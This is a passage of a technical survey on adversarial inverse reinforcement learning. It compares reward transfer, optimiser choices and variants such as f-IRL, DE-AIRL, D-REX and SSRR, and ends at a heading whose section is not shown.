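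AIRL with a state-action reward did better than GAIL on two tasks and worse on the other two. Fu and colleagues call the difference negligible, and it could be noise, since they report means of five runs without a measure of spread. The similar performance was still notable at the time because many researchers expected inverse reinforcement learning to be less efficient than direct imitation.

Restricting the reward to states lowered scores only slightly on Pendulum and Swimmer, but it halved the score on Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, from 1839.8 to 891.9. The evidence that AIRL imitates as well as GAIL therefore comes from the state-action version, while the evidence that its rewards transfer comes from the state-only version. Someone who wants both an accurate copy of the demonstrator and a portable reward may have to train both versions.

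### Rewards that include effort

The gap on the ant may exist because its true reward isn't state-only. Simulated walking tasks usually subtract a penalty for large forces at the joints, which depends on the action. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reran both versions of AIRL on the same two transfer tasks. They observed that the ant trained on the state-only reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over, which they attribute to the missing penalty.

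Their own method lets the reward depend on actions and replaces h with *empowerment*, a measure of how much the agent can influence what happens next. Formally, empowerment is the maximum mutual information between the action and the next state, over all ways of choosing actions. When each action has only one possible outcome, this is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in one step. In the three-place maze, the point's empowerment is log 2 ≈ 0.693 at S, where its two actions lead to different places, and 0 at B and G, where they lead to the same place.

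To estimate empowerment in larger tasks, Qureshi and colleagues train a network to predict which action led from one state to the next. They also reward the policy for reaching states with high empowerment, and they argue that this keeps it from copying a few demonstrations too narrowly. The scores below are means and standard deviations over five runs.

| Reward | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
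|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only | −8.07 ± 0.50 | 175.51 ± 27.31 |
| AIRL, state-action | −19.28 ± 2.03 | 46.12 ± 14.37 |
| Empowerment-regularised, state-action | −7.01 ± 0.61 | 348.43 ± 43.17 |
| Ground truth | −4.98 ± 0.29 | 432.66 ± 14.38 |

These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, since even the ground-truth policies score differently, so it is more informative to compare each method's score with the ground-truth score. AIRL's state-only reward again produced about 41% of the ground-truth score on the ant, although Qureshi and colleagues used a two-layer network for the reward instead of a linear function. The shortfall therefore seems to come from the method itself on this task. The empowerment version reached 81%.

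This success is hard to explain from the theory. If the discriminator were trained to its exact optimum, the learned reward would be the demonstrator's soft advantage with the empowerment terms removed, and it would still depend on the old dynamics. In the three-place maze, this reward is 0.429 for pressing left at S, −1.391 for pressing right at S, and −0.693 for any action at B or G. After the wall moves, pushing left against it forever is worth 4.29 and going right through the opening to G is worth −7.63, so a new agent would stay at the wall.

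The method evidently did better than this in the continuous maze. Perhaps the extra exploration gave the discriminator a wider range of behaviour to learn from; Qureshi and colleagues give a similar explanation. But the approach has no guarantee of working, so it could fail outside the two environments where it succeeded.

Imitation results from 20 demonstrations confirm that AIRL imitates worse when its reward is restricted to depend only on the state. On Half-Cheetah, the demonstrator scored 2140, the empowerment version of AIRL 1870, state-action AIRL 1826, and state-only AIRL 121.

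### Changing the policy optimiser

Fu and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which discards its experience after each update. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC) stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, so it usually needs fewer interactions with the environment. It also adds an entropy bonus with weight α to the reward. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) is closer to TRPO because it learns from recent experience and limits how far each update can move the policy.

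*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared SAC and PPO as the policy optimiser in AIRL. The imitation experiments used four simulated robots, a demonstrator trained with SAC, and five random seeds. AIRL learned faster with SAC than with PPO and came close to the demonstrator's score. However, the SAC version also updated its policy several times for each discriminator update, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the optimiser.

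Zhang and colleagues tested transfer by learning a reward with either PPO or SAC, then training a new policy on it with either algorithm. They tried all four combinations on three changes to a maze and two changes to the ant, which were disabling legs and doubling their length. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. Rewards learned with PPO worked best when SAC trained the new policy, and this combination came close to SAC trained on the ground-truth reward in all five cases. They report these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

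They therefore recommend learning the reward with PPO and using SAC only in the new environment. To check that the result didn't depend on exactly when they stopped training, they repeated the test with six versions of the reward from late in training, and all six transferred well. This is some evidence against forgetting, though all six versions came from the last million steps.

The result is also relevant to the ant task. If g depended only on the state, as Fu and colleagues' theory assumes, a missing penalty for force can't explain the whole gap they found. Part of the gap may arise because the learned reward is hard to optimise. Trust region optimisation scored 315.5 with the true reward, so it could solve the task, but optimising an imperfect reward may require the wider exploration that SAC provides.

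The exact signal the new agent received is less clear. In Zhang and colleagues' written procedure, the agent trains on log D − log(1 − D), not g. This signal would be close to zero after successful training if the formula used the old policy's probabilities. The formula presumably uses the new policy's probabilities instead, which makes the signal equal to f plus an entropy bonus.

### Why SAC might spoil the reward

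Zhang and colleagues support their recommendation with a theorem. Let π be an optimal policy for a state-only ground-truth reward r under the ordinary objective, which has no entropy bonus. Suppose SAC produces the same π from the learned reward r', and the Q values under r' equal those under r minus some function c(s) of the state. Then

r'(s) = r(s) + γE[c(s')] − c(s) + γαE[log π(a'|s')].

Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAC can't separate the reward from the dynamics. To prove this, they write the ordinary Bellman equation for r and the soft one for r', and take the difference. The last term of the difference depends on the policy, and so on the old dynamics. For PPO they use the ordinary equation throughout, so this term doesn't appear.

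The argument is weaker than it looks because the extra term appears only as a result of the theorem combining a demonstrator who ignores entropy with a learner who values it. If both follow the maximum causal entropy model, as AIRL assumes, the same term appears in both equations and cancels. Zhang and colleagues say that Fu and colleagues' theorem on state-only rewards relies on the ordinary Bellman equation, but the proof in the AIRL paper uses the soft Bellman equation.

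The theorem's premises also hold in almost no interesting problem. With finitely many actions, a soft-optimal policy gives every action a positive probability. Such a policy can be optimal without an entropy bonus only if all actions are equally good in every state. The policy π is then uniform, and the extra term is a harmless constant.

A simpler explanation is that SAC counts entropy twice. AIRL's training reward already contains −log π, so PPO also maximises entropy when it runs inside AIRL. SAC adds its own entropy bonus, which makes the policy too random, and g can absorb some of the resulting mismatch with the demonstrator. Removing −log π from the reward before passing it to SAC would test this.

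Zhang and colleagues also tried an optimiser with a deterministic policy and no entropy bonus, and its results varied widely across ten seeds. A deterministic policy explores little, so its behaviour may hardly overlap with the demonstrator's. The discriminator can then easily tell the two apart, which leaves the policy with almost no gradient.

### A failed replication and a different gradient

In *f-IRL*, Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) had far less success with AIRL on SAC. They rebuilt it with a state-only reward and trained it on 1, 4 or 16 demonstrations, but extra demonstrations made no difference. Even after what they describe as tremendous tuning, it reached 19% of the demonstrator's score on Half-Cheetah and at most 1% on three other robots.

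Zhang and colleagues reported near-expert imitation on three of these four robots. Their demonstrator supplied a million recorded steps, and their version updated the policy more often. The state-only restriction probably hurt performance as well, as it did on Half-Cheetah in the other experiments. The two papers suggest that AIRL on SAC can imitate well but is fragile.

Ni and colleagues argue that adversarial training has a more basic fault, similar to the forgetting that led Fu and colleagues to keep old samples. They even claim that rewards learned this way can't train a new policy, but the transfer results above contradict this.

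Their alternative, f-IRL, learns a separate reward network r_θ(s) and tries to match how often the demonstrator visits each state. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward with SAC.
2. Train a classifier on states alone to estimate the ratio ρ_E(s)/ρ_θ(s), where ρ_E and ρ_θ are the shares of time that the demonstrator and the policy spend in state s.
3. Use the ratios to update the reward.

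The update follows the exact gradient of a measure of the difference between ρ_E and ρ_θ. For the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(ρ_E/ρ_θ) over the demonstrator's states, the gradient is

∇L(θ) = −(1/αT) cov( Σₜ ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) ),

where T is the length of a trajectory, α is the entropy weight, and the covariance is over the policy's own trajectories. A step that reduces L raises the reward on trajectories through states that the demonstrator visits more often than the policy does. When the two visit every state equally often, all the ratios are 1, the first sum is T for every trajectory, and the covariance is zero.

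The method needs no shaping function because the reward never has to reproduce an action's log probability. It also works without recordings of the demonstrator's actions.

With the forward divergence, f-IRL's policies reached 82% to 97% of the demonstrator's score on the four robots. Ni and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on rewards learned from a single demonstration. These policies reached 82% to 102% of the demonstrator's score, averaged over three versions of f-IRL. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the older method that follows the likelihood gradient directly, did about as well, at 79% to 96%. f-IRL's gain over AIRL may therefore come less from its new gradient than from keeping the reward separate from the classifier and training the policy properly between updates.

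On the disabled ant, f-IRL scored 141.1 and the older method 145.5. Ni and colleagues compare these scores with 130.3 for AIRL and 315.5 for the ground truth. The AIRL and ground-truth figures match Fu and colleagues' to the decimal, so they appear to be copied. Ni and colleagues also list −29.9 for the transferred GAIL policy, but that is Fu and colleagues' maze score; their ant score was −58.8. Even so, three different methods with state-only rewards have scored between 41% and 46% of the same ground-truth figure. This fits the idea that the state-only form is part of the problem, although here too SAC trained the new policies.

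### Dividing a task into options

Another variant, *oIRL* (Venuto, Precup and colleagues, 2020), splits the demonstrator's behaviour into options. An *option* is a policy for part of a task, with rules for when to start and stop it. To get past a wall, for instance, one option might take the agent to the opening and another from there to the goal. *oIRL* gives each option its own policy, reward and discriminator, and trains a further policy to choose between them.

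The experiments compared versions with two and four options against ordinary AIRL. The scores are means over 100 runs for the ants and 10 for the grid mazes.

| Task | AIRL | Two options | Four options | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with legs doubled in length | −11.6 | 4.7 | −1.7 | 142.9 |
| Ant with one leg shortened | 134.3 | 122.6 | 167.1 | 335.4 |
| Grid maze with a moved gap in a row of lava | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
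| Grid maze with a moved blockade | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 1.00 |

Options helped more when the altered ants also had to solve a maze or push a block aside. When the ant's legs were doubled, AIRL scored 0.02 on the pushing task and the version with four options scored 0.55.

Venuto and colleagues transferred the trained policies without further training, so the scores measure how well a policy performs in an unfamiliar body or maze and don't test the learned rewards.

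The paper proves that each option's reward equals the true reward plus a constant, but the constant can differ between options. Training a new agent on these rewards might well expose this problem. If one option's reward is too high by 1 at every step, the agent can gain by staying in that option, even when another would serve the task better.

### Levels the demonstrator never saw

These tests all change one environment into another, whereas some video games generate a new random level for every episode. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) found that this variety lets AIRL's discriminator take a shortcut.

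Suppose a level can have 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, and the demonstrations cover three of the 60 combinations. The discriminator can then recognise a demonstration by counting objects and enemies, without learning anything about behaviour. In Sestini and colleagues' experiments with few demonstrations, the discriminator's loss quickly fell to zero and the resulting reward was useless.

In DE-AIRL, the learner trains only on a small set of levels, each with one recorded demonstration, so the discriminator can no longer use a level's layout to tell the learner's transitions from the demonstrator's. A new agent then uses the trained reward to learn on the full range of levels.

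Sestini and colleagues also made several changes to stabilise training. They rescaled the reward to a fixed mean and spread, ran three to five rounds of policy training for each update of the discriminator, and extended every episode to the same length. They also used a reward from an earlier iteration in case the final one had overfitted. Both DE-AIRL and the plain version they compared it with include these changes, so the difference between the two comes from the choice of levels.

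In a grid world where the agent has to pass through two or three rooms to reach a goal, DE-AIRL achieved near-expert performance on new levels with 40 demonstrations in 40 levels. With 30 levels, it did well in those levels, but its reward didn't generalise to new ones. Plain AIRL failed with 100 demonstrations and needed 1,000. In three tasks from a dungeon game, DE-AIRL needed 10 to 20 demonstrations, while plain AIRL failed with 100 on all three and with 1,000 on one.

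Sestini and colleagues also compared DE-AIRL with GAIL policies transferred without further training. The scores are averages over 100 episodes on new levels.

| Task | DE-AIRL, 20 or 40 levels | GAIL, same number of levels | GAIL, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal through several rooms | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Collect only red potions | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Reach a goal in a maze | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
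| Defeat an enemy from a distance | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

Unlike the GAIL policy, the new agent had the advantage of practising on the full range of levels. Still, the main reason to learn a reward is to make such practice possible.

In the last task, a state-only reward was enough even though the true reward is given for an action, a ranged attack. The reward network's input includes the enemy's properties, so the effect of an attack probably shows up in the next state. A state-only reward can thus replace some rewards on actions, as long as the action changes the observed state.

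Unlike the maze with the moved wall, these experiments test generalisation to new states rather than new dynamics. The agent sees a map of the level, so the map is part of the state, and the rules of the game stay the same across levels. AIRL's theorems don't cover how g behaves in states that weren't in the training data, but here a convolutional network, a type designed for images and grids, generalised well from a few dozen levels.

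The levels don't satisfy the decomposability condition either, since no state leads to two different levels in one step, so the learned reward may contain a different constant for each level. These constants are harmless as long as the agent can't choose its level and all episodes have the same length, which Sestini and colleagues had ensured for other reasons.

They also tried AIRL without the shaping function h. It did worse on all four tasks, which they attribute to the loss of a disentangled reward. But its task scores were already lower on the training levels, where nothing had changed. Without h, the discriminator's score depends only on the current state, so it is the same for good and bad actions taken there. The ablation is therefore better evidence about fitting the demonstrations than about transfer.

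### Artificial demonstrators and narrow changes

In all these control experiments, the demonstrations came from a trained reinforcement learning agent or a distribution the researchers specified. Fu and colleagues used the same optimiser for the demonstrator and the learner, so the learner could plausibly reproduce whatever the demonstrator did. Human demonstrators hesitate, make systematic mistakes and control robots through a joystick or their own hands. A method that needs 50 demonstrations from an artificial expert might need many more from a person, or might learn the wrong reward.

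Researchers who know the true reward can also use it to choose AIRL's settings, which a user without it can't do. Fu and colleagues chose their settings by grid search, and Sestini and colleagues chose theirs after many preliminary experiments. They may have ranked the settings by ground-truth score, though neither paper specifies this. If so, the published results show what AIRL can do when someone can tell which run succeeded. A user with only demonstrations can check whether the policy looks right in the original environment, but the left-pressing reward shows that this is poor evidence of whether a reward will transfer.

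Most of these comparisons use three to five random seeds, which can be enough to detect large effects. Qureshi and colleagues' gain on the ant is more than seven times its standard error, and their gain in the maze is about three times. Extra seeds repeat the same task with different random numbers, so they can't show how AIRL would perform on a different task.

The range of tasks is narrow. Researchers moved walls, changed the ant's legs or generated new levels, and several papers reused the same maze and ant. None of these tests changed friction or weight, made the outcomes of actions less certain, or used an environment known to violate the decomposability condition in a harmful way, such as the checkerboard. The theory predicts exactly how the learned reward should fail there, so a test would show how much the condition matters in practice.

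These demonstrators were all good at their tasks. Zhang and colleagues warn that when the demonstrator is less skilled, methods that match the demonstrator's behaviour tend to perform at the same level.

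## How noise-based methods extend an AIRL reward beyond the demonstrator

AIRL's training converges when the learned policy behaves like the demonstrator, so poor demonstrations yield a poor policy. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call this a critical flaw of inverse reinforcement learning in general. The usual methods find a reward that makes the demonstrator look near-optimal, even when the demonstrator was trying and failing to do something better.

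In a simple example, a robot can walk at −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres per second, and its ground-truth reward at each step equals its speed. A clumsy demonstrator chooses these speeds with probabilities of 5%, 5%, 20%, 60% and 10%, so it earns an average reward of 0.65 per step, as does an AIRL policy that has matched it. AIRL's score f, which at equilibrium is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability, is highest for a speed of 1 (−0.51) and much lower for a speed of 2 (−2.30). A new policy that maximised f without an entropy bonus would therefore always walk at 1, which avoids the demonstrator's random slips but is still only half the maximum speed.

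Noise-based methods try to improve on the demonstrator by deliberately making the behaviour worse and observing what changes. If random actions slow a robot down, speed is probably part of what the demonstrator wanted, and going faster than the demonstrator did may be better still.

### Ranking trajectories by their noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, introduced disturbance-based reward extrapolation (D-REX), which does not use AIRL. It first trains a policy π_BC by behavioural cloning, then runs that policy while replacing a share η of its actions with random ones:

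π_η(a|s) = ηU(a) + (1 − η)π_BC(a|s),

where U gives every action the same probability. D-REX assumes that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise makes performance worse. A trajectory with less noise therefore ranks above one with more, and nobody has to watch either of them.

To turn the ranking into a reward, D-REX uses the earlier method of Brown and colleagues, trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation, in which a person supplies the ranking. A neural network R_θ assigns a reward to each state, and training minimises

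L(θ) = −(1/|P|) Σ_(i,j)∈P log[ exp R_θ(τᵢ) / ( exp R_θ(τᵢ) + exp R_θ(τⱼ) ) ].

Here R_θ(τ) is the network's total reward along trajectory τ, and P contains the pairs in which τᵢ has less noise than τⱼ. The fraction is the predicted probability that τᵢ is better than τⱼ. It follows the *Luce–Shepard choice rule*, the same exponential formula that the maximum causal entropy model uses for actions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on R_θ.

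Brown and colleagues explain the idea in terms of features. If a feature becomes more common as noise increases, it probably lowers the ground-truth reward. If it becomes rarer, it probably raises the reward, and if it stays equally common, it probably doesn't matter. In the original maze, noise makes the point bump into the wall more often and spend less time at G. If the demonstrator tosses a coin at B, noise doesn't change how often the point goes left there.

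D-REX needs some adjustments to work in practice. For simulated robots, it discards pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3, because too many of those rankings would be wrong, and it compares segments of at most 50 steps instead of whole trajectories. For Atari games, Brown and colleagues added recordings of a player doing nothing and ranked them last. Without these recordings, the new policy sometimes stayed at the start screen and collected a small reward indefinitely. They acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the games into the reward.

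They also offer a theoretical argument that noise lowers performance. Suppose the cloned policy picks the best action with probability β in every state, and there are |A| actions. With noise η, the probability of a mistake is

(1 − β)(1 − η) + η(|A| − 1)/|A|.

This rises with η only if β is greater than 1/|A|, meaning the clone must choose the best action more often than chance would. The formula counts mistakes but doesn't measure how much they reduce the reward. Brown and colleagues extend the argument to errors that compound over time, but their result is an upper bound on the loss, which doesn't prove that the loss grows. Evidence that more noise means less reward therefore has to come from experiments.

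### When a learned reward can beat the demonstrator

The D-REX paper also gives a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator, which applies to any method that learns a reward and then optimises it. Suppose the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, and the learned reward differs from the ground-truth reward by at most ε_max in any state. Let J(π*) be the ground-truth return of the optimal policy and J(D) the average return of the demonstrations. The learned policy must beat that average if

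J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2ε_max / (1 − γ),

where ε_Φ is the largest difference between the two policies' expected totals for any one feature.

In the maze, the optimal policy gets 8.1 and the soft-optimal demonstrator averages 7.86. With γ = 0.9, this gap of 0.24 allows a reward error of only 0.012 per state, even if the learned policy matches the optimal policy's features exactly. Poorer demonstrators are easier to beat. One that tosses a coin at S averages 7.36, which raises the allowed error to 0.037.

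Users cannot check this condition, since it depends on the unknown ground-truth reward. It also gives little guidance on how to satisfy it, because a small ε_Φ means that the learned policy already collects nearly the same features as the optimal one.

Brown and colleagues argue that rankings help reduce the reward error. Suppose the demonstrator picks the best of three actions. A reward of 1 for that action and 0 for the other two explains the choice perfectly, even if one of the others is disastrous. Ranking the two rejected actions rules this reward out. They calculate that each ranking drawn at random would halve the set of candidate rewards, so seven would eliminate 99% of it. However, they note that nobody can draw such rankings in practice.

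Rankings by noise vary much less than random ones. In the walking example, every trajectory mixes the demonstrator's habits with uniform randomness in different proportions, so on average each pair imposes the same constraint that the demonstrator's actions must earn more reward than random actions. A thousand pairs would estimate this constraint more accurately but add no new one. Tasks with many states provide more information because noise also changes where the robot ends up.

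### The size of the gap between trajectories

A ranking also leaves out how much worse one trajectory is than another. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, show what D-REX's loss does in the absence of this information. Take three trajectories with noise levels η₁ < η₂ < η₃ and total learned rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. Hold r₁ and r₃ fixed and write S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Apart from a factor of 1/3, the part of the loss that depends on r₂ is

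−log S(r₁ − r₂) − log S(r₂ − r₃).

Its derivative with respect to r₂ is S(r₂ − r₁) − S(r₃ − r₂). Since S always increases, the derivative is zero only when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, which gives

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2.

The derivative is negative below this value and positive above it, so this is the minimum. The noise levels do not appear in the result, so the middle return would be the same for levels of 0, 0.5 and 1 as for levels of 0, 0.01 and 1.

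Real performance need not fall in this way. Chen and colleagues describe the *noise-performance curve*, the relation between the share of random actions and the total reward, with a four-parameter sigmoid:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

The parameter c sets the height of the drop, x₀ is the noise level at which performance falls fastest, k sets the steepness (negative for a falling curve) and y₀ sets the vertical offset. With c = 1000, k = −10, x₀ = 0.3 and y₀ = 0, the total reward is about 953 at a noise level of 0, 47 at 0.6 and 1 at 1. D-REX's loss would put the middle trajectory at 477, although the policy earns that total at a noise level of about 0.31.

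The theorem somewhat overstates the problem because it treats the three returns as free numbers. A reward network has to give similar totals to similar trajectories, so a run with 1% noise can't be halfway between a clean run and a random one. D-REX also discards such close pairs in its robot experiments. If r₁ and r₃ were free as well, the loss would keep falling as the gaps widened, so the halfway point would not be part of any finite optimum.

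The underlying objection still holds. When people compare two trajectories, they contradict themselves more often if the two are nearly equal in quality, so the rate of contradiction indicates the size of the gap. Automatic rankings always place the trajectory with less noise higher, so they give no evidence of how large the gap is.

### Fitting a curve to AIRL's scores

Chen and colleagues' method, self-supervised reward regression (SSRR), takes the size of the gap from AIRL. It has four steps:

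1. Run AIRL on the poor demonstrations to get a policy π̃ and an initial reward estimate R̃. Run π̃ at many noise levels, mixing in random actions as D-REX does, and add up R̃(s, a) along each trajectory to get its score.
2. Fit the sigmoid σ(η) to these scores by least squares.
3. Train a new reward network R_θ so that its total along each trajectory matches the curve at that trajectory's noise level.
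4. Train a new policy on R_θ.

The loss in step 3 is

L(θ) = E_τᵢ[ ( Σₜ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ) − σ(ηᵢ) )² ],

where ηᵢ is the noise level of trajectory τᵢ. The method is "self-supervised" because it generates its own training targets. Chen and colleagues chose the sigmoid after measuring how noise affected trained policies in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, where this shape fitted the ground-truth scores closely. The shape is plausible for a policy that can correct a few random actions, then fails quickly, and finally has nothing left to lose.

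They describe the sigmoid as a low-pass filter because it keeps the overall trend and removes rapid fluctuations. A neural network's scores can vary erratically between similar trajectories. The target comes from the curve, not the individual score, so an unusually high R̃ has little influence. The drawback is that a lucky run and an unlucky run with the same noise level get the same target.

SSRR trains R_θ on segments of 50 to 500 steps, cut from trajectories of 1,000 steps, and scales the target to the segment's length. A 100-step segment gets a tenth of the full target, wherever it occurs in the trajectory. If a noisy robot walks well for 300 steps and then falls, the steps it spends walking get the same target per step as those it spends on the ground. R_θ has to learn the difference from other trajectories, where steady walking is more common at low noise and falling is more common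 at high noise.

### Noise during AIRL's own training

SSRR has to score policies that act partly or entirely at random, which AIRL may never have evaluated, or may have evaluated only early on and since forgotten. Chen and colleagues therefore propose *Noisy-AIRL*, which adds noise to the policy while the discriminator is still training:

L_D = −E_D[ log D(s, a) ] − E_π_η[ (π(a|s) / π_η(a|s)) log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

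The first average is over demonstrated transitions and the second is over transitions from the noisy policy π_η. The importance weight π/π_η corrects for the extra random actions. Suppose the policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. With η = 0.25, the noisy policy takes them with probabilities 0.725 and 0.275. The weights are 1.103 and 0.727, and multiplying them by the noisy probabilities restores 0.8 and 0.2.

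The weights correct the choice of action within a state but not how often the noisy policy reaches that state. Repeating the earlier calculation of the ideal f shows the effect:

f(s, a) = log π_E(a|s) + log( d_E(s) / d_η(s) ),

where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and d_E and d_η are the shares of time that the demonstrator and the noisy policy spend in state s. In ordinary AIRL the last term disappears once the policy matches the demonstrator. Here it remains, so a state that the noisy runs visit ten times as often as the demonstrator loses log 10 ≈ 2.3. If noise makes the robot fall, f now contains a direct penalty for lying on the ground.

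Random actions that the policy would hardly ever take get weights close to zero, so the discriminator learns little from these actions and much more from the states they lead to. This suits SSRR because the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probability already penalises unlikely actions.

In the simulated experiments, about half of the Noisy-AIRL trajectories had no noise, and the rest had noise levels of up to 0.25. At these levels no weight can exceed 1/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 1.33, which keeps the estimates stable. SSRR then scores trajectories with noise levels up to 1, so the reward estimate must generalise to levels between 0.25 and 1.

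*Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2025) uses noise to give the discriminator more examples of bad behaviour. These are otherwise scarce because the method also trains the policy directly on the expert's actions, so the policy improves quickly. Hybrid-AIRL adds Gaussian noise to the policy's recorded actions, starting with a large amount in each training batch and reducing it towards the end. The noise doesn't change the actions the policy actually takes, so the discriminator learns about worse actions only in familiar states, whereas Noisy-AIRL also exposes it to new states. Hybrid-AIRL tries to match an expert and does not extrapolate beyond one.

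### Why noise lowers AIRL's score

SSRR uses the state-action form of AIRL, without the shaping function h, so at equilibrium its score measures resemblance to the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues don't discuss why the score should also measure performance. The following explanation is an inference from AIRL's formulas.

Consider a single state in which the policy π has matched the demonstrator. Replacing a share η of its actions with random ones lowers the expected score by

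η[ KL(π‖U) + KL(U‖π) ],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The drop is therefore positive unless the demonstrator already acts uniformly at random. For the clumsy walker, the average score falls from −1.16 without noise to −2.08 with only random actions. The formula contains no ground-truth reward, so noise lowers the score in any given state whether the demonstrator is skilled or not.

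When the demonstrator is soft-optimal, AIRL's score is a shaped version of the ground-truth reward, not only a measure of resemblance. The shaping is harmless because SSRR runs its noisy trajectories in the environment where AIRL trained. In the maze, replacing all the actions with random ones lowers both the ground-truth return and AIRL's discounted score by 0.50.

| Demonstrator's probability of going left at S | Ground-truth return, no noise | Ground-truth return, all random | AIRL score, no noise | AIRL score, all random |
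|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 7.86 | 7.36 | −6.74 | −7.24 |
| 0.05 | 2.79 | 7.36 | −3.52 | −8.44 |

The second demonstrator in the table wrongly believes that the opening is on the right. Noise greatly improves its performance, but AIRL's score falls because noisier behaviour resembles the demonstrator's less. AIRL's score therefore cannot be used to detect that demonstrations are worse than random. SSRR depends on the same assumption as D-REX, and a downward curve does not confirm that assumption.

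Most demonstrators who need SSRR lie between these two cases. They do better than chance but have systematic faults, so f is the soft advantage of a reward that does not penalize those faults. Noise then lowers both the policy's resemblance to the demonstrator and its performance, though not necessarily at the same rate.

### When the fitted curve is wrong

Suppose a robot's performance follows the earlier sigmoid and collapses at around 30% noise because the robot falls over. If f penalises the random actions but not the fallen states, AIRL's score may decline in nearly a straight line. A line with the same endpoints would give 382 at a noise level of 0.6, where the robot earns 47. A sigmoid with a small k is almost straight, so it would fit these misleading scores well, and the good fit would hide the error. The extra state term in Noisy-AIRL should reduce this error by lowering the scores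 of fallen states.

SSRR can also distort the curve because its formula adds up R̃ without discounting, while AIRL trained with γ = 0.99. Shaping terms cancel only when the sum uses the same discount factor as training. An undiscounted total is biased towards time spent where the demonstrator's choices are predictable. In the maze, for instance, pressing left at S scores higher than any step at G. The size of this distortion depends on the task, and a good fit to the sigmoid doesn't rule it out.

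Adding noise may be a poor way to degrade behaviour. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* that random actions do little harm while a robot is idle and much more during a manoeuvre, so two trajectories with the same noise level can differ greatly. Some behaviour is also worse than random. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, while one that runs backwards gets a negative reward, and noisy trajectories may contain little backward running.

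An alternative in the 2021 paper is to train several AIRL policies with progressively fewer demonstrations, smaller networks, or a heavier penalty that pushes the policy's weights towards zero. Each policy gets a degradation level, which replaces η in the curve. For example, policies trained on 10, 6, 3 and 1 demonstrations get levels of 0, 0.44, 0.78 and 1. This produces a wider variety of failures, but it requires a separate AIRL run for each level, and the assumed order can still be wrong. In one task, a policy with a heavy penalty performed better than one with a tenth of that penalty.

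Errors in SSRR also pass from one step to the next. A bad initial estimate distorts the curve that sets the targets for the new reward, and the new policy may exploit that reward's faults. In *Aux-AIRL*, Cui, Liu and colleagues propose an end-to-end method that avoids this sequence of separate optimisations.

### Where the information about better behaviour comes from

SSRR's training data need not contain any behaviour better than the AIRL policy's own. The highest target is the curve's value at zero noise, which is 953 in the earlier example. The sigmoid approaches 1,000 only at negative noise levels, which no trajectory has, so 1,000 is never a target. A policy can beat the demonstrator only if R_θ gives even higher totals to behaviour that the noisy trajectories rarely or never show.

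The walking robot suggests how this could happen. As noise rises from 0 to 1, the share of steps at speed 1 falls from 60% to 20%, while the share at speed 2 rises from 10% to 20%. A reward with a separate entry for each speed can be fitted to predict the noise level from these shares. Because speed 1 indicates low noise and speed 2 indicates high noise, the fitted reward will assign a higher value to speed 1, the demonstrator's habit, than to speed 2, the better action, and SSRR would gain nothing over AIRL.

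Suppose the reward must be linear in speed. The average speed falls from 0.65 to 0 as noise rises, so the reward increases with speed, and the best action is always to walk at 2. The trajectories and targets are the same as before, so the improvement comes entirely from assuming that the trend from random to mediocre behaviour continues beyond mediocre behaviour.

A neural network falls somewhere between the table and the straight line. It can continue a trend into states that no trajectory has reached, and regularisation, which SSRR uses, probably makes the continuation smoother. But nothing in the loss determines the network's output in those states. If the ground-truth reward were highest at a moderate speed, extending the trend would send the robot past the optimum. The reinforcement learning in the last step searches for behaviour that scores well under the learned reward, whether or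 not the extrapolation is correct.

AIRL's reward estimate influences R_θ only through the four parameters of the sigmoid. When all trajectories have the same length, y₀ adds a constant to every step, and c changes only the scale, which matters little unless the optimiser uses an entropy bonus. That leaves k and x₀, which describe how quickly performance falls and at what noise level. AIRL's preference for walking at 1 over walking at 2 therefore doesn't pass directly into the new reward. This could explain why an estimate that measures resemblance to a poor demonstrator can still help a policy surpass that demonstrator.

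AIRL's policy may be at least as important as its reward estimate, because it generates every trajectory that R_θ learns from. A behavioural clone recovers poorly from random actions, so even a little noise can produce trajectories that are nearly all bad. AIRL's policy was trained by acting in the environment and should recover more often, so its trajectories should worsen more gradually as noise increases, giving R_θ a fuller range of behaviour to learn from. Chen and colleagues note that other inverse reinforcement learning methods could also supply the policy and the initial reward estimate.

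## Experiments on noise-based reward extrapolation

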